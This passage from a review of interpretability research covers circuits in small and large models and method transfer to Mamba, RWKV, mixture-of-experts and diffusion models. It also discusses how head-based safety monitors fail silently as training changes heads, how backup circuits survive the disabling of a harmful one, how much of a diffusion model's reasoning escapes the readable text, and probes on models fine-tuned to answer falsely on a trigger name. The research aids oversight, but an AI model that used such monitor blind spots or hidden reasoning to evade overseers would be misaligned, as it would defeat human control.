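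Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. The rest used lines, three-dimensional curves and other arrangements that the researchers left unexplained. The threshold for a circle was strict and many of these networks had weakened attention, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary transformers. The results are still a reason not to assume that a simple task has only one solution.

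*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are closer than they seem. If a network keeps the two inputs on separate circles, their combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the Pizza algorithm's discs are a flat projection of that torus. Networks trained on modular addition also tend to end up with the same geometry in their output scores. On this view, the same shape recurs across networks, though the steps that produce it can vary. The argument covers only modular addition.

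### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and their sums don't wrap around, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, still found circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models sums of two numbers below 100, which the models solved with 77% to 98% accuracy. The models represent a number's size on a line and its position within repeating cycles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37, the first three circles encode that it is odd, is 2 more than a multiple of 5 and ends in 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle.

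Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on one sum and replacing its activations for the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for that different number. A curve with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

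Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. The Pizza algorithm also begins with circles and ends with a circular representation of the sum, so the evidence does not firmly distinguish the two. They accept that the models may use other methods alongside the Clock algorithm, particularly Llama, where the helix of the sum had a weaker effect. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied the same three models and concluded that the models add using a collection of rules of thumb held in particular neurons.

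Periodic representations have therefore carried over from the small transformer better than the exact algorithm has. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic structure in the number representations of all the language models it examines. Whether a simple classifier can read a number's remainder from that structure depends on the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer had a decisive effect. If a long number takes up several tokens, the model must compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles form. If the whole number is one token, other solutions are possible, and the result varies with the optimizer. This suggests that the small transformer formed circles because its task was already modular.

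Llama also uses its addition mechanism on tasks where a dedicated network probably would not. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested it on cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. Probes trained on ordinary addition found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, rather than the twelve-position circle one might expect from the small transformer. Steering along those circles changed the model's answers to the cyclic questions. The model had already learned a general way to add from its training data, and it seems to have reused it.

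### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go into a shop and the text continues "John handed a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the indirect object to the other name in 99.3% of cases. The task has since become a standard test case, even for Mamba, an architecture without attention heads.

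The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the answer, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head passed to a chosen later component with that head's output for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. A large drop in the preference for "Mary" meant that the connection mattered.

The circuit works by eliminating the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, together with previous-token heads, detect the repetition in a different way. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this record to direct the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

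The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but they start copying the name when researchers remove the regular name movers. In total, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It performed well on several measures but failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests, and they barely examined the MLPs.

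### Which parts move and which stay

The Pythia models were saved at intermediate points in training, which allows a direct test of whether such circuits last. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each stage they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

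Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function while a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

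To find out whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the name circuit separately. They removed the heads responsible for a step and divided the effect by that of removing everything that could influence the same stage:

importance = effect of removing the expected heads / effect of removing all relevant heads.

Once the circuit had formed, these shares changed little. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. The same steps appeared in the larger models, although the 160-million-weight model did the task without duplicate-token heads. Heads that suppress a repeated name reduced support for the right answer in GPT-2 but increased it in Pythia, where they mostly suppressed the wrong name.

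This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change. But the evidence comes from one family of models, all trained on the same data, and from tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may have more possible solutions, and even modular addition has more than one. With a share of 50%, other mechanisms could also play a large part. The study covered only pretraining, so it didn't test what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might change.

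Comparing separately trained models is a harder test than comparing successive versions of one model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained transformers from different random starting points and compared their heads layer by layer. Heads in the middle layers matched least well, and the mismatch was greater in deeper models. Unstable heads in the deeper layers tended to matter more than their stable neighbours. The residual stream was comparatively stable, which fits the earlier finding that networks resemble each other more in their overall representations than in their parts.

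The level of detail in a circuit's description also affects how stable the circuit looks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were far more consistent across examples of a task than circuits made of neurons or sparse autoencoder features. But the more consistent circuits were also less distinct from the circuits for other tasks. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and this trade-off may not persist in larger ones.

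Circuits also change in size as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found more components in the circuits of larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the share of connections in a circuit fell from about 30% in the smallest Pythia model to about 3% in one with 1.4 billion weights. These results are compatible because the larger model has many more connections in total. The larger models' circuits usually gave the right answer but reproduced the full model's probabilities less closely. A larger model's circuit can therefore be enough for the task being studied while omitting more of what the model computes.

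### Starting from a large model

Researchers can also look for circuits directly in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tried this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The model had to give the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question, assuming it already knew which answer was right. Path-tracing methods from small models worked with little change and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

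The explanation of those heads was less successful. The heads appeared to use a feature for "the nth item in a list", and on ordinary questions the researchers could reduce them to a few dimensions without loss of performance. When the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this feature only partly explained the heads' behaviour. The methods worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but the resulting explanation still depended on the format of the questions.

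Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a second network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, then discard the weak links and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they test their main conclusions by changing features in the original model.

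Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before features for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the same question and also found a group of neurons for Texas. This is modest evidence that two separately trained models take a similar intermediate step.

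Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line of a couplet. Suppressing those features changed how the line ended. Researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they would leave out the central step of the induction circuit, in which the later head finds where to attend.

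### What safety work needs from a circuit

A monitor that reads a particular head, or an edit that disables one, works only while that head keeps the same function. A monitor attached to the name-mover head in Pythia-160m after 20 billion tokens of training would, by 30 billion tokens, have been reading a head that no longer did that job. The model's performance did not change, so it would have given no warning. Developers who use such tools need to find the component again after each round of training. This is easy for induction heads, because a repeated random sequence reveals them, but most other heads have no test as simple.

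To predict a model's errors, it is more important to know its algorithm than where the algorithm's parts are located. Olsson and colleagues followed a model through the opening of *Harry Potter* and found that it got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A network that adds by the midpoint method is most likely to fail on nearly opposite numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of errors in ten-digit sums, in which internal noise pushes a carried digit over a boundary and leaves the answer off by one. Such predictions hold whichever heads carry out the algorithm, but they fail if the new model uses a different algorithm. The Clock and Pizza networks show that equally accurate models can use different algorithms.

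To rule out a dangerous behaviour, researchers must know every route by which the model could produce it. The backup name movers show how difficult this is, because they contributed almost nothing until researchers removed the heads they replace. An engineer who found a harmful circuit by studying the model's normal operation, then disabled it, could leave similar backups in place.

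## Findings tested outside the standard transformer, 2024 to 2026

The circuits in the previous section all depend on attention heads, but some newer language models have few heads or none. Others generate many words at once instead of one at a time. Researchers can use these models to test whether methods developed on standard transformers still work elsewhere and, if they do, whether the results are similar.

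### A running state in place of attention

A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token for its attention heads to consult, which makes long texts expensive. Mamba and RWKV, two architectures from 2023, instead keep a state of fixed size and update it at every token. For a single channel of a Mamba layer,

h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + B(t) · x(t) and y(t) = C(t) · h(t),

where x(t) is the input at token t, h(t) the state and y(t) the output. A(t) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives, B(t) sets how much of the new token enters, and C(t) sets what the layer reads out. If A stays at 0.9, about 12% of a token's contribution remains after 20 more tokens. At 0.99, about 82% remains. Mamba computes all three quantities from the input, so it can learn to store a name and ignore a comma. Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few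 before it, and a gate, which multiplies the output by another function of the input.

RWKV uses a form of linear attention. In its simplest version, each token adds the product of a value v and a key k to a memory matrix M, and the layer reads the matrix with a query q:

M(t) = M(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ and output = M(t)q(t).

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If two keys overlap, a query for one also returns part of the other. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the central failure of the simple version.

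Transformer methods could fail on these designs for two reasons. The designs have no attention pattern to inspect, and they keep all earlier tokens in one shared state, so researchers cannot swap the record of a single token. But every layer still adds its output to a residual stream, so methods that need only that stream had a good chance of working.

### Three methods that worked unchanged

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such methods, starting with steering. They gave models questions with two possible answers, one of which displayed a behaviour such as sycophancy or refusal. The steering vector was the difference between average activations, as in the sentiment experiments. They compared Mamba, with 2.8 billion weights, to BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability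 of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and barely affected sycophancy in either. RWKV, with 7 billion weights, responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so they overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

Paulo and colleagues also applied the same subtraction to the running state, which has no counterpart in a transformer. Adding the resulting vector once, just before the answer, could make RWKV write its story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together helped only slightly more than steering just one, perhaps because changes to the stream already affect the state.

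The second method, the tuned lens, uses a small trained map to turn each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same weights to encode tokens and to score them.

The third method uses probes to find knowledge that a model does not express. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", where the models answered truthfully, and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe based on differences between averages had a mean score of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, but scores varied widely between tasks. In Mamba, this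 probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring, and the split in BTLM was similar.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the methods largely work "out-of-the-box". That is fair for these three methods, but they all read or change activations at a given place in the network. None traces how information moves between tokens, where the architectures differ most.

### Part of a circuit in Mamba

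In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million weights chooses between names, a task that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2. In their sentences, two of three named friends give something to the third, and the model named the third friend about 96% of the time.

Mamba has no attention heads to trace, so the researchers asked which layers had to pass information between tokens. Within a layer, only the convolution and the state can do this. The convolution feeds the state, so they could cut off both by replacing the convolution's inputs with activations from a sentence that had a different answer. They began with every layer cut off, then restored layers one at a time, choosing whichever raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 appeared in every set they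 found, and layer 39 was always restored first.

The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward, so the name "Isaac" enters the state at the comma after it. The researchers computed an average activation for each name. When they subtracted one name's average from the input to the state and added another's, the model's answer changed accordingly more than 95% of the time. Names therefore behave like directions here, as sentiment does in GPT-2. An average taken from any of the first three names in a sentence worked at the other two positions, but much less well at the fourth and fifth names, which are repetitions. The convolution reaches back only two tokens, too few to detect a repetition, so some earlier layer must do that.

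They also adapted edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. The usual version sums the scores across all positions, while theirs keeps a separate score for each position. The scores indicated that layer 39 passes its result almost entirely to the last token. When they removed layer 39's connections to all other positions, the circuit's accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

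Ensign and Garriga-Alonso identified layer 39 as important and found a way to control it, but they could not say what information the layers before it exchange, why the names shift, or how later layers turn the result into an answer. The algorithm is therefore unknown, including whether Mamba eliminates the repeated names, as GPT-2 does.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports another causal test, in which replacing one activation in a small fine-tuned Mamba restored about 98% of the lost score on two toy tasks. Only one layer remained after the replacement, so the result shows little about how the network reached its answer.

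### Mamba's hidden attention

The running state is less alien to attention than it looks. If the state starts at zero, one can write out Mamba's output at the third token as

y(3) = C(3)A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + C(3)A(3)B(2)x(2) + C(3)B(3)x(3).

This is a weighted sum of the three inputs, which is also what an attention head computes. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, gave the general weight of token j in the output at token i:

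α(i, j) = C(i) · A(j+1) · … · A(i) · B(j).

Mamba's weights form a table like a transformer's attention pattern, but they can be negative and need not add up to 1. The first token's contribution also passes through every later update, so one value of A near zero erases everything stored before it in that part of the state. A transformer head, by contrast, can attend to the first token and skip the second regardless of the tokens that follow them.

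The rewriting is exact for the state-space calculation, but transformer tools still had to be adapted. Each channel has its own set of tables, about a thousand times as many as in a comparable transformer, so Ali and colleagues averaged them. They also had to change a method for explaining individual predictions to account for the gate. Their formula leaves out the gate and the convolution. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) added both and extended the idea to RWKV and other architectures.

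In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) objected that attention is often an unreliable explanation. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output backwards through the network while keeping the total the same. The standard procedure broke this rule at three of Mamba's components. One was the gate, which multiplies two factors. If the factors are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but the standard procedure credits each factor with 12, doubling the total. They corrected this by treating half of the product as a constant. With new rules for all three components, the method gave more faithful explanations than the attention-based ones.

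In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used hidden attention to choose which activations to amplify. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models, which they attribute to relieving a bottleneck. But in Mamba they selected 668 of 768 candidates, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck.

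### Models that combine both designs

Many recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, alternate recurrent layers with fewer ordinary attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how the two kinds of layer work together in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They gave models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

In the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an attention layer looks up the answer, but the three recurrent layers before it determine what to look for. When researchers took the output of those recurrent layers at the last token of a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another, the model gave the first key's value in 97–99% of cases. When they removed that output instead, the attention layer almost stopped attending to the right key–value pair, but the model still answered correctly on the main set of prompts.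 Later attention layers compensated, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2, so a removal test alone would not have revealed the recurrent layers' function.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the corresponding layers in Granite with those from Qwen. Granite then found the right value 92–94% of the time, without any change to either model's weights. Different companies had trained the two models separately, using different recurrent designs. This is unusually strong evidence that a function, not only the method for finding it, can recur in another architecture. However, the task was artificial, and in larger Qwen models the function was spread over a chain of layers.

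### When a test changes which experts run

Mixture-of-experts models keep attention but complicate causal tests in a different way. Suppose a layer's router runs the two experts with the highest scores, and the second and third experts score 0.30 and 0.29. Changing an activation in an earlier layer may reverse their order, so that a different expert runs. The change in the model's answer then reflects both the changed activation and the switch of experts, and Barez and colleagues point out that these two effects are difficult to separate.

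*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that even in GPT-2, the measured importance of one component partly depends on the state of others, which can hide a component or exaggerate its role. Routing makes this dependence abrupt because a tiny change can bring in a new block of weights.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, addressed part of the problem by calculating each expert's contribution under the routing that actually occurred. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the right completion, then restored the output of a layer or a single expert from the run without noise. In a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the recovery produced by restoring its whole layer. In Mixtral, which has eight experts per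 layer and runs two, restoring the selected expert helped less than restoring the other active one, but restoring the pair the router had chosen helped more than restoring other pairs.

A successful test on a layer therefore does not mean that a single expert stores the fact. Lu and colleagues warn that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts. Because the method keeps routing fixed, it also cannot predict what would happen if an engineer disabled an expert and the router chose another.

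### Language models that fill in many positions at once

A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked or random tokens and revises the whole block over many steps. Many experiments on ordinary models rely on a single score for the next token, such as the preference for "yes" over "no" after a harmful request. A diffusion model computes a score for that position at every step, using the text on both sides, and may later replace the token. Researchers must therefore decide which step to measure, and a high score at an early step may not predict the final text.

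In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. They had to choose whether to train on masked or visible positions, and whether to steer every position at each step or only the masked ones. The autoencoders' features were interpretable, and steering with them often worked better than in comparable ordinary models. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much the model's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, but in early layers the loss sometimes fell. A reconstruction that lowers the loss has changed the model's computation, so a low loss no longer shows that the reconstruction is faithful.

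The timing of steering also matters in diffusion models. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked features in four of them. In the small model MDLM, half of the signal for a text's topic had formed after 2% of the steps, and half of the signal for sentiment after 23%. In Dream, all the tracked features formed in the last quarter of the steps. Steering with constant strength, as is done in ordinary models, lowered the quality of the text. Steering most strongly while the relevant attribute was forming gave a better balance between control and quality.

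In the same study, features from MDLM and SEDD, two small models with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, had an average similarity of 0.08. Features from MDLM and Dream, which differ in architecture and size but have the same kind of objective, had an average similarity of 0.23. This suggests that the objective can matter more than the architecture, although both values are low and only four models were available for comparison.

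In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a diffusion version of Google's Gemma 4. Between steps, this model passes on both a token and a vector for each position. They measured the longest chain of calculation that the model can perform without producing anything readable. This chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma model if the vectors count as unreadable, but 1.1 times as long if they count as readable.

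The vectors were largely readable. Each one is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's current predictions. When the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, code and science. More than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position.

The model reasoned in a less familiar order. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to put the answer before the explanation, it first wrote 9, worked out the explanation and then changed the answer to 8. In another task it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and then replaced it, so the finished text did not show that step.

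### Reasoning in activations

Some experimental models feed vectors back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes can find meaningful directions in these vectors, and that steering along these directions improves performance in models with up to 8 billion weights. Engels and colleagues cite other work in which researchers decoded intermediate steps with the logit lens, a simpler, untrained version of the tuned lens.

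*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns taken as signs of latent reasoning also appeared in comparable models that did not feed vectors back, and even in untrained models. A readable pattern is therefore weak evidence without such a comparison, as with the sparse autoencoders that "explained" random networks. The favourable result for DiffusionGemma may not extend to latent-reasoning models, because DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors towards real tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a different architecture, or heavy reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read.

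### What worked unchanged and what researchers rebuilt

| Method | Tested on | What researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, tuned lens and probes (Paulo and colleagues) | Mamba; RWKV for the first two | Nothing essential |
| Circuit tracing (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso) | Mamba | Cut off convolutions and states instead of heads; scored each position separately |
| Attention maps (Ali and colleagues) | Mamba | Derived the maps from the state equations |
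| Relevance propagation (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) | Mamba | Wrote new rules for three components |
| Causal tracing of facts (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3, Mixtral | Held the choice of experts fixed |
| Sparse autoencoders and steering (Wang and colleagues) | Dream, LLaDA | Chose new training positions; steered at every step |

The methods that needed no changes work on the residual stream at one place and time. Researchers had to rebuild the ones that follow information between tokens, experts or steps. Most of these studies tested whether a method works, not whether the new model contains the same mechanism as a transformer. The main exception is the study that exchanged layers between Qwen and Granite.

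Barez and colleagues write that researchers have adapted several techniques to other architectures "with varying success", and that early results suggest some findings about transformers reflect general properties of neural networks. They say it is still unclear which findings do. They also say nobody has yet established how a recurrent model's state stores information, whether it contains superposition, or how to trace causes through its updates.

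## What reinforcement learning for reasoning changes inside a model

Most language models in use were trained further after pretraining to turn them from text predictors into chat assistants, and many were also trained to reason at length. This further training can change a model without altering its architecture. If it mainly reuses what pretraining built, features and circuits found in a base model should still describe the models made from it. If it replaces those features and circuits, researchers need to examine the model again after every stage.

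### From base model to chat model

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. A prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes, with phrases such as "the apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model finds the answer with a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information about the phrase at the first mention of "F". The second group picks up the object's position in the text, rather than its name, at the second mention of "F". The third carries that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to attend to "apple".

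The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, setting all other heads to their average activation. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on chat conversations, the circuit kept 97% of the full model's accuracy. The two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82% accuracy on the box task, compared with 66% for the original Llama, and the circuit kept 88–89% of their accuracy. A new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, roughly the original circuit plus additions. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the original Llama's circuit improved its performance, so the models still encode information in compatible ways.

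Sparse autoencoders also often keep working after a model is trained further. One trained on the base version of Mistral-7B works almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, except on the fewer than 1% of activations that are extremely large. The transfer failed for an early Gemma model with 2 billion weights, which fine-tuning had changed unusually much. Whether tools built for the original model still work may therefore depend on how much the new training changes the weights.

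### How to compare a model before and after training

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. If we trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and compared their features, many of the differences would come from the autoencoders, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can share as few as 30% of their features.

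A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for both models. Researchers run the same text through the base model and the tuned model, and the crosscoder combines the two activations at each token into a single set of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E_base · a_base + E_tuned · a_tuned + b).

It then reconstructs each model's activations from f, using a separate set of vectors for each model. Every feature therefore has two vectors, d_base and d_tuned, and their lengths show where the feature matters:

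share = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

A feature with a share of 0.5 is equally strong in both models, and one with a share near 1 appears only in the tuned model. If a feature's length is 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the other, its share is 0.75.

The penalty that keeps the list sparse can distort this comparison. It grows with the length of both vectors, so training can reduce it by shrinking a vector that contributes little to the reconstruction. A feature that exists in both models may then seem to exist in only one. The title of Minder and colleagues' paper refers to such artifacts.

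A transcoder adapter compares calculations instead of activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, kept the base model's MLP in each layer and trained a small sparse network T to run beside it, so that

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x).

Every feature in T describes something that training changed. The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled model's attention layers alone produced little reasoning. With the adapters added, the combined model wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of that model's gain in accuracy.

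Few of the adapter features seemed to concern reasoning. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 by the text that activated them, and classified 48% as ordinary language features, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as behaviour typical of reasoning models. By this rough count, the distilled model had acquired more subject knowledge than mechanisms for reasoning.

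Hu and colleagues also traced why the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. In one competition problem, it reached the correct answer, 70, and then gave "Wait" the highest probability as the next word. Two groups of features were responsible: one that raised the score of words such as "wait", and one that was active on formatting tokens in the prompt. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the answer itself or from any feature that checked it. Removing both groups, about 2.4% of all adapter features, cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. "Wait" is therefore poor evidence that this model has detected a mistake.

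### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce reasoning models by steering the base models they came from. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained by reinforcement learning from base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Four others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned on examples of reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning.

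The researchers first needed a list of reasoning behaviours, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. They averaged each reasoning model's activations within each sentence it wrote and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they selected had 5 to 15 features. A language model then described each feature from example sentences. These short lists of features were much more stable than the long ones that autoencoders usually learn. When the researchers retrained one of the autoencoders with new random seeds, 93% of the features matched on average.

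Next they tried to induce these behaviours in the base model. They fed it text written by the reasoning model and marked every place where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each behaviour, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small additional network set the strength of the steering.

In the final test, the base model wrote the answers while the reasoning model ran alongside it. If both predicted the same next token, the combined system wrote that token. If they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which behaviour was due, and the system steered the base model with the matching vector. Venhoff and colleagues measured success as

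recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is an accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model scored 61.1%, its ORZ version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, which is a recovery of 60%.

| Reasoning model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | MATH500 | Further 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
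| ORZ-7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the others, which matches the average of the four distilled models and QwQ together. The distilled models alone average about 8%, and the two smallest recovered essentially nothing. All three 32-billion-weight reasoning models started from the same base model, so different base models do not explain the contrast.

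Several controls support the method. Steering with a randomly chosen behaviour lowered recovery from about 77% to 20–28% in the two ORZ models tested. Steering along random directions made the base model perform worse than it did with no steering. For the ORZ models, the system steered only 5–12% of tokens, so the base model generated most of the answer without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The first claim is better supported, but "when" includes both where to intervene and which behaviour to trigger, and the hybrid relies on the full reasoning model to decide both. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can carry out these behaviours on cue, but not that the cues are simple or that training changed little to produce them. With the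 two larger ORZ models, about half the gain on the harder problems remained unexplained.

Low recovery in distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues accept that it could come from limits in how they trained the vectors. A distilled model also imitates its teacher's wording, and R1-Distill-32B disagreed with the base model on about 23% of tokens, compared with 12% for ORZ-32B. A handful of vectors may be too few to reproduce so many differences, even if some are only stylistic. Hu and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that distillation installs new behaviours, because the features behind "Wait" relied mainly on representations the base model already had.

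### Two kinds of training from one starting point

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained their own models to compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more closely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used full solutions written by a larger model, while reinforcement learning used the models' own attempts, so the training text still differed.

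Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both improved the models' mathematics, but only reinforcement learning reliably preserved other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a common-sense test before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Crosscoders showed that the tuned models shared most features with the base model, but supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once gave the same result, as did two-model crosscoders when the experiment was repeated with Llama 3.1 8B.

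The researchers also compared the 50 most distinctive features at five points in training. Supervised fine-tuning formed its distinctive features early, and many of them stayed on the list. Under reinforcement learning, the list changed almost completely from one point to the next and began to settle only near the end. A feature found halfway through a reinforcement learning run may therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

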